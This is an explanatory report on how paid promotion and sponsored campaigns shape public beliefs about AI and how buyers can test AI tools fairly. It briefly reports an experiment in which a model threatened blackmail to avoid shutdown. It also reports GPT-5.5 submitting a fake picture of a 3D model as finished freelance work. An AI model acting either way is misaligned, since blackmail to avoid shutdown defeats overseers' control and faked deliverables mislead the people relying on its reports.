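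Half of the participants talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3, an OpenAI model, and half to a version of ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s. The description of the chatbot made more difference with GPT-3. People who thought the chatbot cared wrote to it more warmly, and it replied more warmly, which made the description partly true. A sponsored video could help users in the same way if it led them to persist with a tool and give it better instructions. Their higher opinion of the tool would then be partly justified.

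Negative descriptions have had less effect in these experiments. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, told 33 people that an AI system had worsened earlier users' performance and 31 people that it had improved it. The task was to recognise letters flashed on a screen, and the AI was again fictional. Both groups expected to do better with the system switched on. In an online follow-up, 90 people read only the negative description, and about half of them had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. Even those people expected to be somewhat faster with the AI, but no longer expected to get more answers right.

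Only 27 of the 64 people in the laboratory said afterwards that they had fully believed in the AI, which may have weakened the descriptions' effect. But if the result holds, and one paragraph from a researcher barely changes people's expectations of AI, one sponsored post may not change them much either. Years of advertising could still have contributed to the participants' optimism, along with films, news and their own use of AI.

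None of these experiments showed people a sponsored message. The researchers made the claims themselves, and participants had no obvious reason to doubt them. An advertisement comes from a company that wants a sale, and it competes with many other messages. The experiments establish that a claim about AI can raise expectations and sometimes affect later experience, but not how often paid posts do so.

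### What else could make people overconfident

The best-documented alternative to promotion as an explanation for people's beliefs about AI is the fluency of chatbots' answers. Steyvers and colleagues raised people's confidence in a chatbot's answers by lengthening its explanations, without any advertising. Some people read fluent chatbot explanations every day but may see a sponsored post about AI only once a week.

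Personal use can also make the error worse. In their third study, Yu and colleagues randomly assigned people to do two small jobs with a chatbot or alone, then let them choose whether to use it for two more. Those who had started with the chatbot chose it 44.5% of the time, and the others 27.7%. They were also more inclined to think it was faster for jobs on which it saved no time on average. The effect appeared within a single session, and a month of use might teach people more, but METR's developers had typically used language models for tens or hundreds of hours before the trial and were still wrong about their speed.

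These results show that people overestimate AI even when the experiment contains no promotion. Promotion could still have influenced the beliefs that participants brought with them. Yu and colleagues found that people expected far more help from AI than from another person, but promotion, news coverage and good experiences with harder tasks could all have produced that difference.

The evidence on the other explanations is weaker:

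- Unpaid enthusiasm can spread the same selected successes as an advertisement, as the viral demonstrations of AutoGPT did in 2023. Some enthusiasts may also be repeating what they saw in a paid post, in which case promotion caused their message indirectly.
- News coverage has grown along with everything else. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *What do Americans think AI is?*, found that 48% of American adults had heard or read a lot about AI, up from 26% in 2022. Advertising, ordinary use and news all increased over those years, so the trend can't separate them.
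- Pressure from employers could explain why developers use tools that they do not trust. It explains use better than belief, because a manager can require a programmer to open Copilot but can't make her think that it works. A worker who has to report savings may still talk herself into believing in them.
- Experience with old or free models should mostly push the other way, towards underestimating what the best systems can do.

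The trend among developers also suggests that promotion isn't the main influence on their beliefs. Spending on digital advertising for generative AI in the United States more than doubled in 2025, yet developers in Stack Overflow's survey that year trusted AI's accuracy less than respondents had in 2024. Trust might have fallen further without the advertising, but if promotion were the main influence, trust would probably have risen with spending.

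Promotion can influence beliefs more among people who have never tried the product. In February 2026, 51% of American adults did not use chatbots, according to Gottfried and colleagues, so their beliefs about AI came largely from other people. But non-users may see less promotion. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 53% of people who had not used AI in the past month had heard at least a moderate amount about it, compared with 91% of heavy users.

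### People who expect too little

Underestimates of AI are easy to miss, partly because overestimates cancel them out in an average. If half of a company's staff overestimate a tool's success rate by 20 points and the other half underestimate it by 20, the average error is zero, even though everyone is wrong. The first half will rely on output they should check, and the second half will do by hand what the tool could do for them.

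Outdated experience is probably the most common reason people underestimate AI. Someone who tried a chatbot in 2023 and gave up after it invented a reference may remember it accurately, but that system no longer represents what is available. Promotion can help here, because even a hand-picked demonstration of a current model may bring that person's estimate closer to the truth.

Heavy advertising might also make people expect too little. Nearly a quarter of the advertisements at the 2026 Super Bowl promoted or used AI, according to Research!America's *As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts* (2026), while public opinion leaned towards seeing AI as more of a risk than a benefit. The timing alone does not show that the advertisements affected opinion, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center has no earlier figure for comparison because its first round of these AI questions began on 17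 February, after the game.

One way a backlash could work is that a user who expects too much may mark a product down for disappointing her. In an experiment on video games that Kosch and colleagues describe, players who had first seen good ratings for an unenjoyable game judged it more harshly than they otherwise would have. The mouse experiment faintly hints at the same effect. The mouse with the most elaborate AI story received the lowest average usability score, 73 out of 100 compared with 83 for the plain mouse, but that difference did not hold up in the more suitable statistical test.

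Promotion can also make people more suspicious in general. Readers trust a message less when a label reveals that it is sponsored, and people who see many AI advertisements may start to discount everything they hear about AI, including accurate reports. Ruby Liu, a researcher on the mental-health experiment, suggested to Zewe that telling people to be suspicious of one thing "might just" make them more suspicious in general. If so, advertising by careless companies hurts companies whose claims are true.

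However, a campaign could make an AI company less popular without lowering anyone's estimate of what its models can do. Between the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring and summer surveys, opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61%, while expectations of AI's effect on the country hardly changed.

### Putting a number on promotion's share

The share of the public's error that promotion explains depends on three quantities. If *e* is the proportion of people who have seen paid promotion of a tool, *d* is the average lasting rise in their estimate of its success rate, and *b* is the average overestimate in the whole population, then promotion's share is:

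*e* × *d* / *b*

Suppose people overestimate a tool's success rate by 20 points on average and 40% of them have seen paid promotion for it. If the promotion raised the estimates of those who saw it by 5 points, it accounts for 2 of the 20 points, or 10% of the error; if it raised them by 15 points, the share is 30%. These numbers are invented, and none of the studies described here measured *e* or *d* for sponsored posts about AI. For everyday chatbots, the lower figure seems more likely, because people readily overestimate AI after using it themselves. For a specialised tool that few people have tried, the share could be well over half, because a sponsored demonstration may be nearly all that a buyer has seen.

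A laboratory test of a sponsored video would measure *d* for one video. Finding promotion's share in the real world would take a larger experiment, in which a social media company stopped showing paid AI posts in some randomly chosen cities for several months and kept showing them elsewhere. Choosing whole cities would also capture what people pass on to their friends, which a comparison of individuals would miss. Researchers would measure the success rate of a named tool's current version and compare residents' estimates with it.

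If individual answers vary by about 25 points, the experiment would need roughly 9,800 people in each group to detect a one-point difference, and more because people in the same city influence each other. The company could remove only the paid posts it knows about, so unlabelled ones would remain. If estimates came out the same in both sets of cities, fluent answers and personal experience would be better explanations for the public's overconfidence than labelled paid promotion.

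## Paid campaigns about AI risk and regulation

Political groups, charities and covert networks also pay for messages about whether AI is dangerous, who should build it and how governments should regulate it. A buyer can test whether a coding agent fixes 80% of bugs, but nobody can run 100 trials to find out how often advanced AI leads to catastrophe, or whether selling chips to China makes the United States safer. Voters therefore have to rely more on other people's judgement, so it matters more whether someone paid for it.

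### Build American AI

In early May 2026, WIRED published Taylor Lorenz's investigation of Build American AI, a dark-money group (a US political nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors publicly). It is affiliated with Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates). The newsletter article *The Influence Machine* reports that Leading the Future has raised more than $140 million in contributions and commitments. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

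Build American AI's campaign offered creators $5,000 for a TikTok video. Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), a Chinese commentary on paid messages from both sides of the AI debate, gives the same price. Some posts praised American AI and others warned about China. The organisers encouraged influencers to discuss how Chinese progress could threaten American jobs, data privacy and national security, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. One sample script ended, "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!"

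The campaign looked for women who post about family and lifestyle and whose followers lean left. Those followers might well have distrusted the same message from a technology investor or a Republican strategist. When WIRED sent questions to Build American AI, a Republican operative answered them.

WIRED found posts that were labeled as ads but did not name Build American AI. When a mother praises American innovation in such a post, her followers can tell that she was paid but not who paid her. An ad label is enough for a shampoo advertisement because the advertisement also shows the brand.

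Other groups have used the story for their own purposes. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, named three firms as funders in the title of its press release, *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026). But *The Influence Machine* lists Brockman and Lonsdale as donors, not OpenAI and Palantir, and a company president's donation does not necessarily reflect company policy. *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026), published online by the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, used WIRED's findings to argue that the United States exaggerates the threat from Chinese AI. It also put the super PAC's fundraising at "hundreds of millions" of dollars.

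### Following the links

The most detailed evidence about undisclosed political posts on AI comes from Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, an investigation that Philip Dowdell published on 16 November 2026. It concerns Urban Legend, a right-wing influencer marketing firm. Dowdell's argument has four steps:

1. Influencers on X posted shortened links to articles about AI. A reader who clicked usually passed through an address at mycreator.studio before reaching the article, too quickly to notice. That address contained a code for the creator and the campaign. Websites often track clicks, but here a third party did the tracking instead of the site that the reader was visiting.
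2. Several clues connect mycreator.studio to Urban Legend. In 2022 WIRED identified another web address that the firm used, and links from that address had already passed through mycreator.studio in 2021. Many of the newer links also end at pages whose addresses give "urban_legend" as the source of the visit. None gives another source without also naming Urban Legend.
3. An archived copy of Urban Legend's software from December 2023 contains its agreement with creators, which promises them "fees for Conversions". A conversion is a tracked action such as a click, a sign-up or a donation. One influencer, who had shared more than 100 of these links, invited her followers to become paid influencers too and gave them a referral link to the firm.
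4. Dowdell counted each promoted article as one campaign. He found more than 8,000 posts with such links, most of them not about AI. At least two dozen campaigns did concern AI, and more than 80 influencers took part in them.

The most common AI campaigns either attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" or supported the Trump administration's position on chips and China, including Nvidia's sales there. Most of the rest opposed regulation or defended the industry in other ways. Only three of the promoted articles urged caution about AI. Dowdell examined one right-wing firm, so that proportion can't be generalized to all paid messages on AI.

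The links are much better evidence about Urban Legend than about its clients.

| Claim | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The influencers used Urban Legend's links | Shared tracking address, "urban_legend" in page addresses | Strong |
| Urban Legend paid them for clicks or actions | Its 2023 agreement, one influencer's recruitment post | Fairly strong |
| Someone also paid for the articles | Trending Politics filed four of its five as sponsored | Strong for those four |
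| A particular company or group paid for a campaign | The article suited its interests | Weak |

One post is an exception to the last row because it carried an ad label and mentioned Build American AI. For the others, Dowdell had to infer the client from the content. Some campaigns promoted Nvidia's letter on openly available models or an interview with its former chief executive, Jensen Huang. Others promoted articles by an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a dark-money group linked to the presidential adviser David Sacks. Nvidia gained from some of these campaigns, but so did its shareholders and the politicians who had approved the sales. A website could also have paid for promotion to attract readers. Urban Legend sometimes runs campaigns that conflict with each other, so identifying one client doesn't help much to identify the next. The firm declined to comment.

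Model Republic's publisher, The Midas Project, campaigns on the conduct of AI companies, so it had more reason to look for hidden support for the industry than for hidden opposition. But it reported the three cautionary articles and published its data, and anyone can check where the links lead.

Other outlets stated the findings with more certainty when they repeated them. Dowdell wrote that more than 80 influencers had "likely" received payment for posts on a range of AI subjects. *Influencers were paid to back Donald Trump's Nvidia AI chip export* (Udinmwen, 2026) presented the payment as fact and described all 80 as promoting chip exports. It also credited them with reaching 14 million followers, but that total may count people more than once if they follow several of the accounts, and most followers never see a given post.

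How Urban Legend pays its creators may also affect what they write. A creator paid per click has a reason to alarm people, while one paid a flat $5,000 fee earns the same even if the post is dull.

### Matching words and fake accounts

Without links like these, investigators often have to rely on similar wording. In January 2026 the Republican congressman Brian Mast was promoting the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill that would have had Congress review exports of advanced AI chips to US adversaries. According to Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, influencers began attacking the bill on 15 January, the day after President Trump formally approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. They used nearly the same words and made the same spelling mistake.

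Mast accused the influencers of taking money to copy Nvidia's talking points. The Daily Caller News Foundation noted no direct evidence of payment. A shared mistake is strong evidence that the posts came from a common source, because people writing separately would rarely make the same one. But it is only weak evidence of payment, since activists also copy one another without being paid.

Fake accounts conceal who is paying and invent the people who seem to be speaking. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers*, published on 10 November 2026, describes more than 400 apparently fake accounts on X, Bluesky and Reddit that posed as ordinary people, including a nurse's aide and a pencil-sketch artist. Over the previous year, they posted thousands of times, mostly in favour of Nvidia's position on chip exports, and replied more than 100 times to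 one leading supporter of export controls. The same accounts backed one side in Sudan's civil war, which suggests a network for hire. Model Republic traced the network to an Israeli influence operation that says it has closed. Nvidia said it had only recently learned of the accounts and could not find out who was behind them.

Astroturfing can also imitate the press. In April 2026 Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, received questions from a "Michael Chen" of the news site *The Wire by Acutus*. Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* concluded that Chen was a bot and that AI had written the site's articles attacking critics of the industry. It also found links between the site and Targeted Victory, a consulting firm that works for the super PAC Leading the Future. Those links make the super PAC a plausible funder, but they don't show that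 it ordered the articles.

### Chinese networks and data centres

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, both probably from China, that the company banned. The first group wrote comments and comic strips that blamed AI data centres for higher electricity bills, and fake accounts posted them on X with links to real news stories. OpenAI thinks the operators worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients, which would make their posts a form of paid promotion. The second group criticised American tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI connected it to X accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised.

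Most of the posts drew little or no visible engagement, and OpenAI gave the activity the lowest rating on a scale of how far such operations spread.

OpenAI has a stake in this subject because it needs new data centres and one of the networks had attacked it by name. Outsiders can't inspect the ChatGPT accounts, so they must take the company's word for where the operators were. Its finding that the campaigns failed is easier to believe, because a successful foreign campaign would have given OpenAI a better argument against its critics.

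Americans' opposition to local data centres grew a lot between the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring and summer surveys. The fake accounts' posts can't plausibly explain that growth because almost nobody engaged with them, although there may be other, undiscovered networks. The public was also worried about the cost of electricity before the fake accounts took up the issue.

*Feds Think AI Critics Are Foreign Agents* (Klippenstein, 2026) reports that the US government has nonetheless treated foreign influence as a reason to suspect domestic critics. In September the Justice Department warned that anyone who furthers a foreign power's goals in public, including at demonstrations, must notify the government or risk prosecution. Klippenstein, who is strongly critical of the administration, reads the warning as a threat to opponents of AI. If officials use it that way, a few ignored posts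 will have done more to discredit real protesters than to change opinions about data centres.

### Paid warnings about AI

Groups that warn of AI's dangers pay creators too. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, wants governments to ban the development of superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. In 2025 and 2026, the videos on its own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). ControlAI also sponsored an episode of the science show SciShow that drew 1.8 million views.

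The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, gives grants to creators. It has funded 30 projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month. According to Huxiu, it also spent $8 million on advertising in politically important states, including the story of a mother whose child had died by suicide. A related campaign, Protect What's Human, uses a public relations firm to recruit creators. On its public recruitment page, the firm asks for construction workers, teachers, parents, musicians and veterans. Like Build American AI, the campaign sought people viewers would see as ordinary and independent.

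These sums are hard to compare with the other side's. Leading the Future's $140 million is for elections in general, and an unknown part of the operation's money went to creators. Donors sympathetic to AI safety have spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade, but mostly on research and on persuading experts and officials.

ControlAI has been more open about its role than Build American AI was. Its partnerships with SciShow and the animation channel Rational Animations were public, and the Rational Animations video ended by asking viewers to support ControlAI. A commenter under *RA x ControlAI video* on the forum LessWrong thought general advice would have been less likely to betray viewers' trust. The request was self-interested, but it let viewers see whose message they had watched. Some individual creators also raise money in public. One who makes videos about the threat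 of extinction appealed for donations in *Videos covering AI news and politics* on Manifund.

Grants are harder for viewers to recognise than sponsored episodes, because one grant can support months of videos. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in California for experienced creators, required participants to devote 60% of their output during that time to AI's effects on society. They could cover job losses instead of extinction, and could presumably reach their own conclusions. But a follower who noticed that a creator had suddenly started covering AI would not have known that the fellowship required it. There seems to be no audit of how often creators disclose such grants.

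At least one offer was much more controlling. In September 2026, the physicist and YouTuber Sabine Hossenfelder said she had refused an offer from a lobbying firm that wanted her to say AI would destroy humanity. The firm would not name its client. According to Huxiu, it had already decided which papers she should cite and what fear she should show on camera. Nobody has publicly identified the client, so her account is not evidence against ControlAI or FLI in particular, but it shows that people who want to spread alarm about AI also make hidden, scripted offers.

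Warnings about AI, like product videos, can depend on selective demonstration. In a widely reported Anthropic experiment, a model threatened blackmail in up to 96% of trials to avoid a shutdown. The researchers had deliberately removed its acceptable options, and Huxiu points out that most headlines omitted this. Drew Spartz, who makes AI safety videos, told an audience in Berkeley that his video about the experiment did poorly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a word he justified with a detail from Anthropic's paper. The video then reached 10 million views.

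An extreme test can still be useful evidence, because if an AI system could cause a disaster, even one genuine failure is worth knowing about, however hard researchers had to search for it. But the 96% result doesn't measure how often the model blackmails ordinary users.

The paid messages also simplify what experts think. The home page of ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* says that "top experts" consider the extinction risk comparable to nuclear war. Some do, but the Inquirer's article reports that most experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. Both statements can be true, because a serious risk need not be imminent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, in which between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human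 extinction. A video can fairly say that many experts are worried, but not that experts agree.

A creator may not share the sponsor's view. Hank Green, who made the SciShow episode with ControlAI, said afterwards that he leaned toward thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", though he took the opposing arguments seriously and wanted his audience to hear several views. Viewers who took the episode as Green's own estimate of the risk would have been mistaken.

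Critics object to the campaigns for different reasons. Sacks blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of AI, although he has a super PAC of his own. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, argues that the money on both sides has polarised policymakers at a time when AI's effects on civil rights need more of their attention.

### Why the payer can stay hidden

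The FTC's disclosure rules for commercial posts exempt political messages, and the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which oversees campaign finance, has never adopted rules for paid posts by influencers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Political campaigns are quietly paying influencers to support candidates*. Four states have their own rules, but only for state and local races.

It isn't always clear whether a post about AI is commercial, like "try ChatGPT", or political, like "vote for this candidate". If a chipmaker paid someone to argue for looser export rules, the post would promote both a policy and the company's sales. No case seems to have settled how the FTC would treat such a post.

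Campaign finance records may never name a paid influencer, because campaigns for federal office don't have to report what their contractors pay subcontractors. Dark-money groups don't have to publish their donors either, so a viewer might learn that Build American AI paid a creator and still not know who provided the money.

In June 2026 the Democratic congressman Mark Takano introduced a bill that would make influencers disclose payments from candidates and political committees. The bill could expose many paid endorsements in elections, but it would probably not cover posts like those in the WIRED investigation, because a nonprofit that buys general praise for American AI is not a candidate and usually not a political committee.

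Social media rules can discourage creators from disclosing that they were paid. TikTok bans paid political content, so a creator who labels such a post risks its removal. Katie Porter's campaign for governor of California paid Sander Jennings $22,000. Jennings said they had agreed to put the disclosure in the comments because of TikTok's ban. In seven posts supporting Porter, reporters found the disclosure only in a hidden section for comments that TikTok had flagged as potentially offensive.

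*Pay to Say* (2026) reports that 35% of the TikTok influencers NewsGuard approached in a sting before the 2026 midterm elections agreed to promote candidates for money without disclosing the payment. The offers concerned candidates, not AI, and some influencers who agreed might not have posted. Still, at that rate a campaign could get 20 influencers to agree to secret endorsements by approaching about 57, even if most creators are honest.

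Disclosing who funds an ad seems to affect how persuasive it is. Ridout, Franz and Fowler (2015), in *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors*, found that attack ads from unknown groups were more persuasive than similar ads from candidates, but that this advantage disappeared when people learned who the groups' donors were. Backers of AI companies and wealthy supporters of regulation therefore both have a practical reason to advertise through groups with unfamiliar names.

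### What the messages change

A campaign can change how dangerous people think AI is, or how much they care about AI compared with issues like rent or crime. A change in how much they care can change their votes even if they think AI is just as dangerous as before.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Match with her views on AI | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Match on everything else | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Total if AI counts for 5% | 0.425 | 0.485 |
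| Total if AI counts for 20% | 0.50 | 0.44 |

A voter prefers candidate B at first. If a series of videos makes her give AI 20% of the weight in her choice, she switches to candidate A, although she has not changed her mind about AI or either candidate.

There is good evidence that a single political advertisement changes opinions very little. *The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small Regardless of Context, Message, Sender, or Receiver* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reported 59 experiments from the 2016 US presidential campaign, which tested 49 advertisements on about 34,000 people, some of whom saw an unrelated advertisement instead. On average, an advertisement moved people's opinion of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, equivalent to one viewer in 20 moving by a full point and the rest not moving. The effect on voting intentions was too small to distinguish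 from zero. Attack ads were about as effective as positive ones, and results were similar for Democrats, Republicans and independents.

Messages about AI policy could have larger effects than messages about Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton in the autumn of 2016, when almost every American already had a view of both candidates. Fewer people have firm opinions about AI policy. In *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small?*, Broockman and Kalla (2022) found that information about Joe Biden moved voters more than information about Trump, whom they already knew much better. Few voters know as much about chip exports as they did about Biden or Trump.

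Any effect may also fade quickly. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011) randomised about $2 million of advertising for the governor of Texas. Their paper, *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, reports that the ads strongly affected voters' preferences but that most of the effect soon disappeared. A sponsored video from spring may have little effect on a vote in November unless the sponsor keeps paying for more.

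The best experiments on warnings about AI used news headlines instead of paid posts. *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe but did not reduce concern about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Every group worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

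This weakens the objection that paid warnings about extinction distract the public from everyday problems. It doesn't answer Hickok's objection, because a legislature has time for only a few bills even if survey respondents are very concerned about everything. Concern also differs from estimated probability, since someone can move from "somewhat" to "very" concerned about extinction without thinking it more likely.

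*Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) reports a 2018 experiment that tested a message similar to the one Build American AI paid for. Some of the 2,000 American adults surveyed read a short text about AI competition with China. One version argued that the United States must stay ahead, and another described the dangers of an arms race. Everyone then rated their support for more investment in military AI and for more cooperation with China. People who had read about the dangers favoured cooperation over investment. Those who had read that America must stay ahead supported both about equally, as did people who had read nothing. This suggests that appeals to national competition may not do much to turn people against cooperation, though creators they trust might be more persuasive than a survey text.

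Media campaigns have a clearer effect on attention. For *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, King, Schneer and White (2017) persuaded 48 mostly small news outlets to join an experiment. Small groups of these outlets published articles on the same policy subject in a randomly chosen week. Twitter users wrote about 13,000 more posts on the subject that week than they otherwise would have, equal to about 63% of a normal day's discussion. Nobody paid influencers to spread the articles, but Urban Legend's campaigns also try to get several sources to raise one subject at the same time.

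ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, says the group aims to close an "awareness gap", and there is evidence of one. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships. The Frame Fellowship also pays more directly for attention to AI than for a particular conclusion about it, since it requires creators to devote 60% of their output to the subject.

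No published experiment seems to have tested any of these sponsored political posts about AI, from either side, with and without the payer's name. The studies of other messages suggest that a single post would probably change few people's estimates of AI's risks, but that dozens of creators raising the subject in the same week could noticeably increase how much people talk about it.

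## Correcting for promotion when adopting tools and when forecasting

A buyer choosing a coding agent and a forecaster estimating when AI will do most freelance work both have to use claims from people who profit if others believe them. Both can go wrong by believing too much or dismissing too much. The buyer has the easier job because she can test the agent on her own work before she pays for a year's subscription.

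### Two ways to choose badly

Buying a tool that doesn't work is the better-known mistake. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program from the medical-records company Epic that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Wong, Otles and colleagues checked the program against 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and measured 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021). The program missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and 88% of the stays it flagged were false alarms.

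A buyer can also misread its own results. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 jobs, saying that a new voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The workers' union replied that calls were rising and that managers were offering overtime to answer them. The bank apologised in August and reversed the cuts.

Rejecting a tool that works attracts less attention than adopting one that fails, because there is no visible failure to investigate. Breast screening is one of the few areas where researchers have measured the loss. Freeman, Geppert and colleagues (2021), in a review for Britain's screening committee, found that 34 of 36 AI systems were less accurate than a single radiologist. The British programme did not adopt AI for routine use, which was the right decision on that evidence. But Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) then reported a Swedish trial of a newer system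 with more than 105,000 women. Radiologists working with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual method, and had 44% fewer scans to read. A programme that still rejected AI because of the 2021 review would find about 140 fewer cancers for every 100,000 women it screened, although some of those cancers might never have caused harm.

People may also reject a tool because they have seen it make a mistake. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster.

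### A trial that the seller doesn't control

A trial can protect a buyer from both mistakes if the seller has no say in the tasks, the grading or the number of attempts.

1. Draw the tasks before seeing the tool. The buyer lists last quarter's finished jobs and picks 30 at random. Someone who has already watched the seller's demonstration will tend to pick jobs that resemble it. For software jobs, she also has to hide the finished fix, which an agent might otherwise find in the project's history.
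2. Write down what counts as success. "Passes our tests, and a senior developer accepts it without changes" leaves less room for argument than "useful". The grader shouldn't know whether a colleague or the tool did the work.
3. Count every attempt. If the tool succeeds on its third try, the record should show two failures and a success.
4. Record time and money. The clock starts when someone begins writing the prompt and stops when the work is acceptable, so it includes review and repairs. Feelings are no substitute, since the developers in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.
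5. Test the version that staff will use. LeMagIT's *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026) describes an Anthropic model that does very well at its high-effort setting, where it is expensive, and less well at medium and low effort. A trial at the top setting would tell a company little about the cheaper one.
6. Repeat the trial when the model changes, with the same tasks and the same definition of success.

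Letting another AI do the grading can save money, but it can also overrate a new model. The Remote Labor Index team, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects, tried automated grading in 2026. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan, reports that the graders had worked on older models but overrated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nearly threefold. In one project GPT-5.5 submitted a fake picture of a 3D model, and a grader could detect the fake only by opening the 3D file.

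A trial of this kind can be cheap enough that a buyer gives up little by refusing a seller's free credits. In *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on 21 programming tasks the day after the model's release. They counted 63 runs, three per task, and the model solved the task in 58 of them. The runs cost $75 in total, and the median run took 5.4 minutes.

The model solved 20 of the 21 tasks at least once, so three of its five failures came from one task. Repeated runs show how consistent a tool is, but 63 runs on 21 tasks are weaker evidence of how it will handle new work than single runs on 63 tasks would be.

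### What 18 successes in 30 tasks can show

If a tool completes 18 of 30 tasks at the first attempt, its measured success rate, *p*, is 60%. The true rate could be some way off, because another 30 tasks might have been easier or harder. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *n* = 30 tasks and *z* = 1.96, the value for 95% confidence, the range is about 42% to 75%. The buyer can't tell whether the tool fails on more than half of her work or succeeds on nearly three-quarters of it. But she can reject a seller's claim of 90% success, because a tool that good would succeed on 18 or fewer of the 30 tasks only about once in 65,000 trials.

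She would need about 370 tasks to narrow the range to 5 points either way. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the success rate at which the tool pays for itself. If that rate is 40%, the 30 tasks she has already run are enough, but if it is 65%, she should keep testing.

Reusing the same tasks makes it easier to compare a new model with an old one. The new model might complete 24 of the 30, solving seven that the old one failed and failing one that the old one solved. The other 22 tasks don't help to separate the models because both got the same results on them. If the models were equally good, a split of seven to one or wider, in either direction, would happen by chance about 7% of the time. The new model is probably better, though the buyer might want to test a few more tasks before she pays extra for it.

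### When nobody catches the failure

A 60% success rate can be a bargain or a disaster, depending on what happens to the failures. Say each job takes a person an hour, at $60. A run of the tool costs $2 and a review costs $15. In the trial, reviewers caught 10 of the 12 failures, and staff redid those jobs by hand. The reviewers passed the other two, which a more thorough check found later. If an undetected failure costs *L* dollars, the average cost of a job with the tool is:

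$2 + $15 + (10/30 × $60) + (2/30 × *L*) = $37 + *L*/15

| Cost of an undetected failure | Average cost with the tool | Cost by hand | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $44 | $60 | The tool |
| $345 | $60 | $60 | No difference |
| $1,000 | $104 | $60 | By hand |

The tool has the same success rate in every row, but it is worth buying for a marketing team whose uncaught errors cost $100 and not for an accounts department whose uncaught errors cost $1,000.

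The calculation assumes that people working by hand never let a bad job through. If they let through one in 30, the break-even cost rises from $345 to about $520. A fair trial therefore has to check human work as thoroughly as the tool's.

The break-even figure is also much less certain than the success rate, because it depends on only two undetected failures. With two in 30, the true rate could be from about 2% to 21%, so the break-even cost could be from about $150 to $1,100. Even if the thorough check had found none, the true rate could be nearly 10%. A buyer whose mistakes cost several hundred dollars each needs a longer trial, or she can limit the tool to jobs where mistakes are cheap.

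### Trials that measured the work as well as satisfaction

Two British government evaluations of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into office software, show how much the choice of measurement matters. Both covered the last three months of 2024. The Government Digital Service gave Copilot to 20,000 civil servants and reported in June 2025 that it saved them 26 minutes a day, based on the users' own estimates.

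In an evaluation published in August 2025, the Department for Business and Trade gave out 1,000 Copilot licences and observed staff doing set tasks. Most users (72%) were satisfied. In the observed tasks, people with Copilot summarised reports and wrote emails faster and better. They made slides faster but worse, and they were slower and less accurate at analysing data in spreadsheets. The evaluation found no robust evidence that time savings had made the department more productive. The observed tasks involved few people, so the individual results are uncertain, but unlike the satisfaction score, they would help a manager decide who should get a licence.

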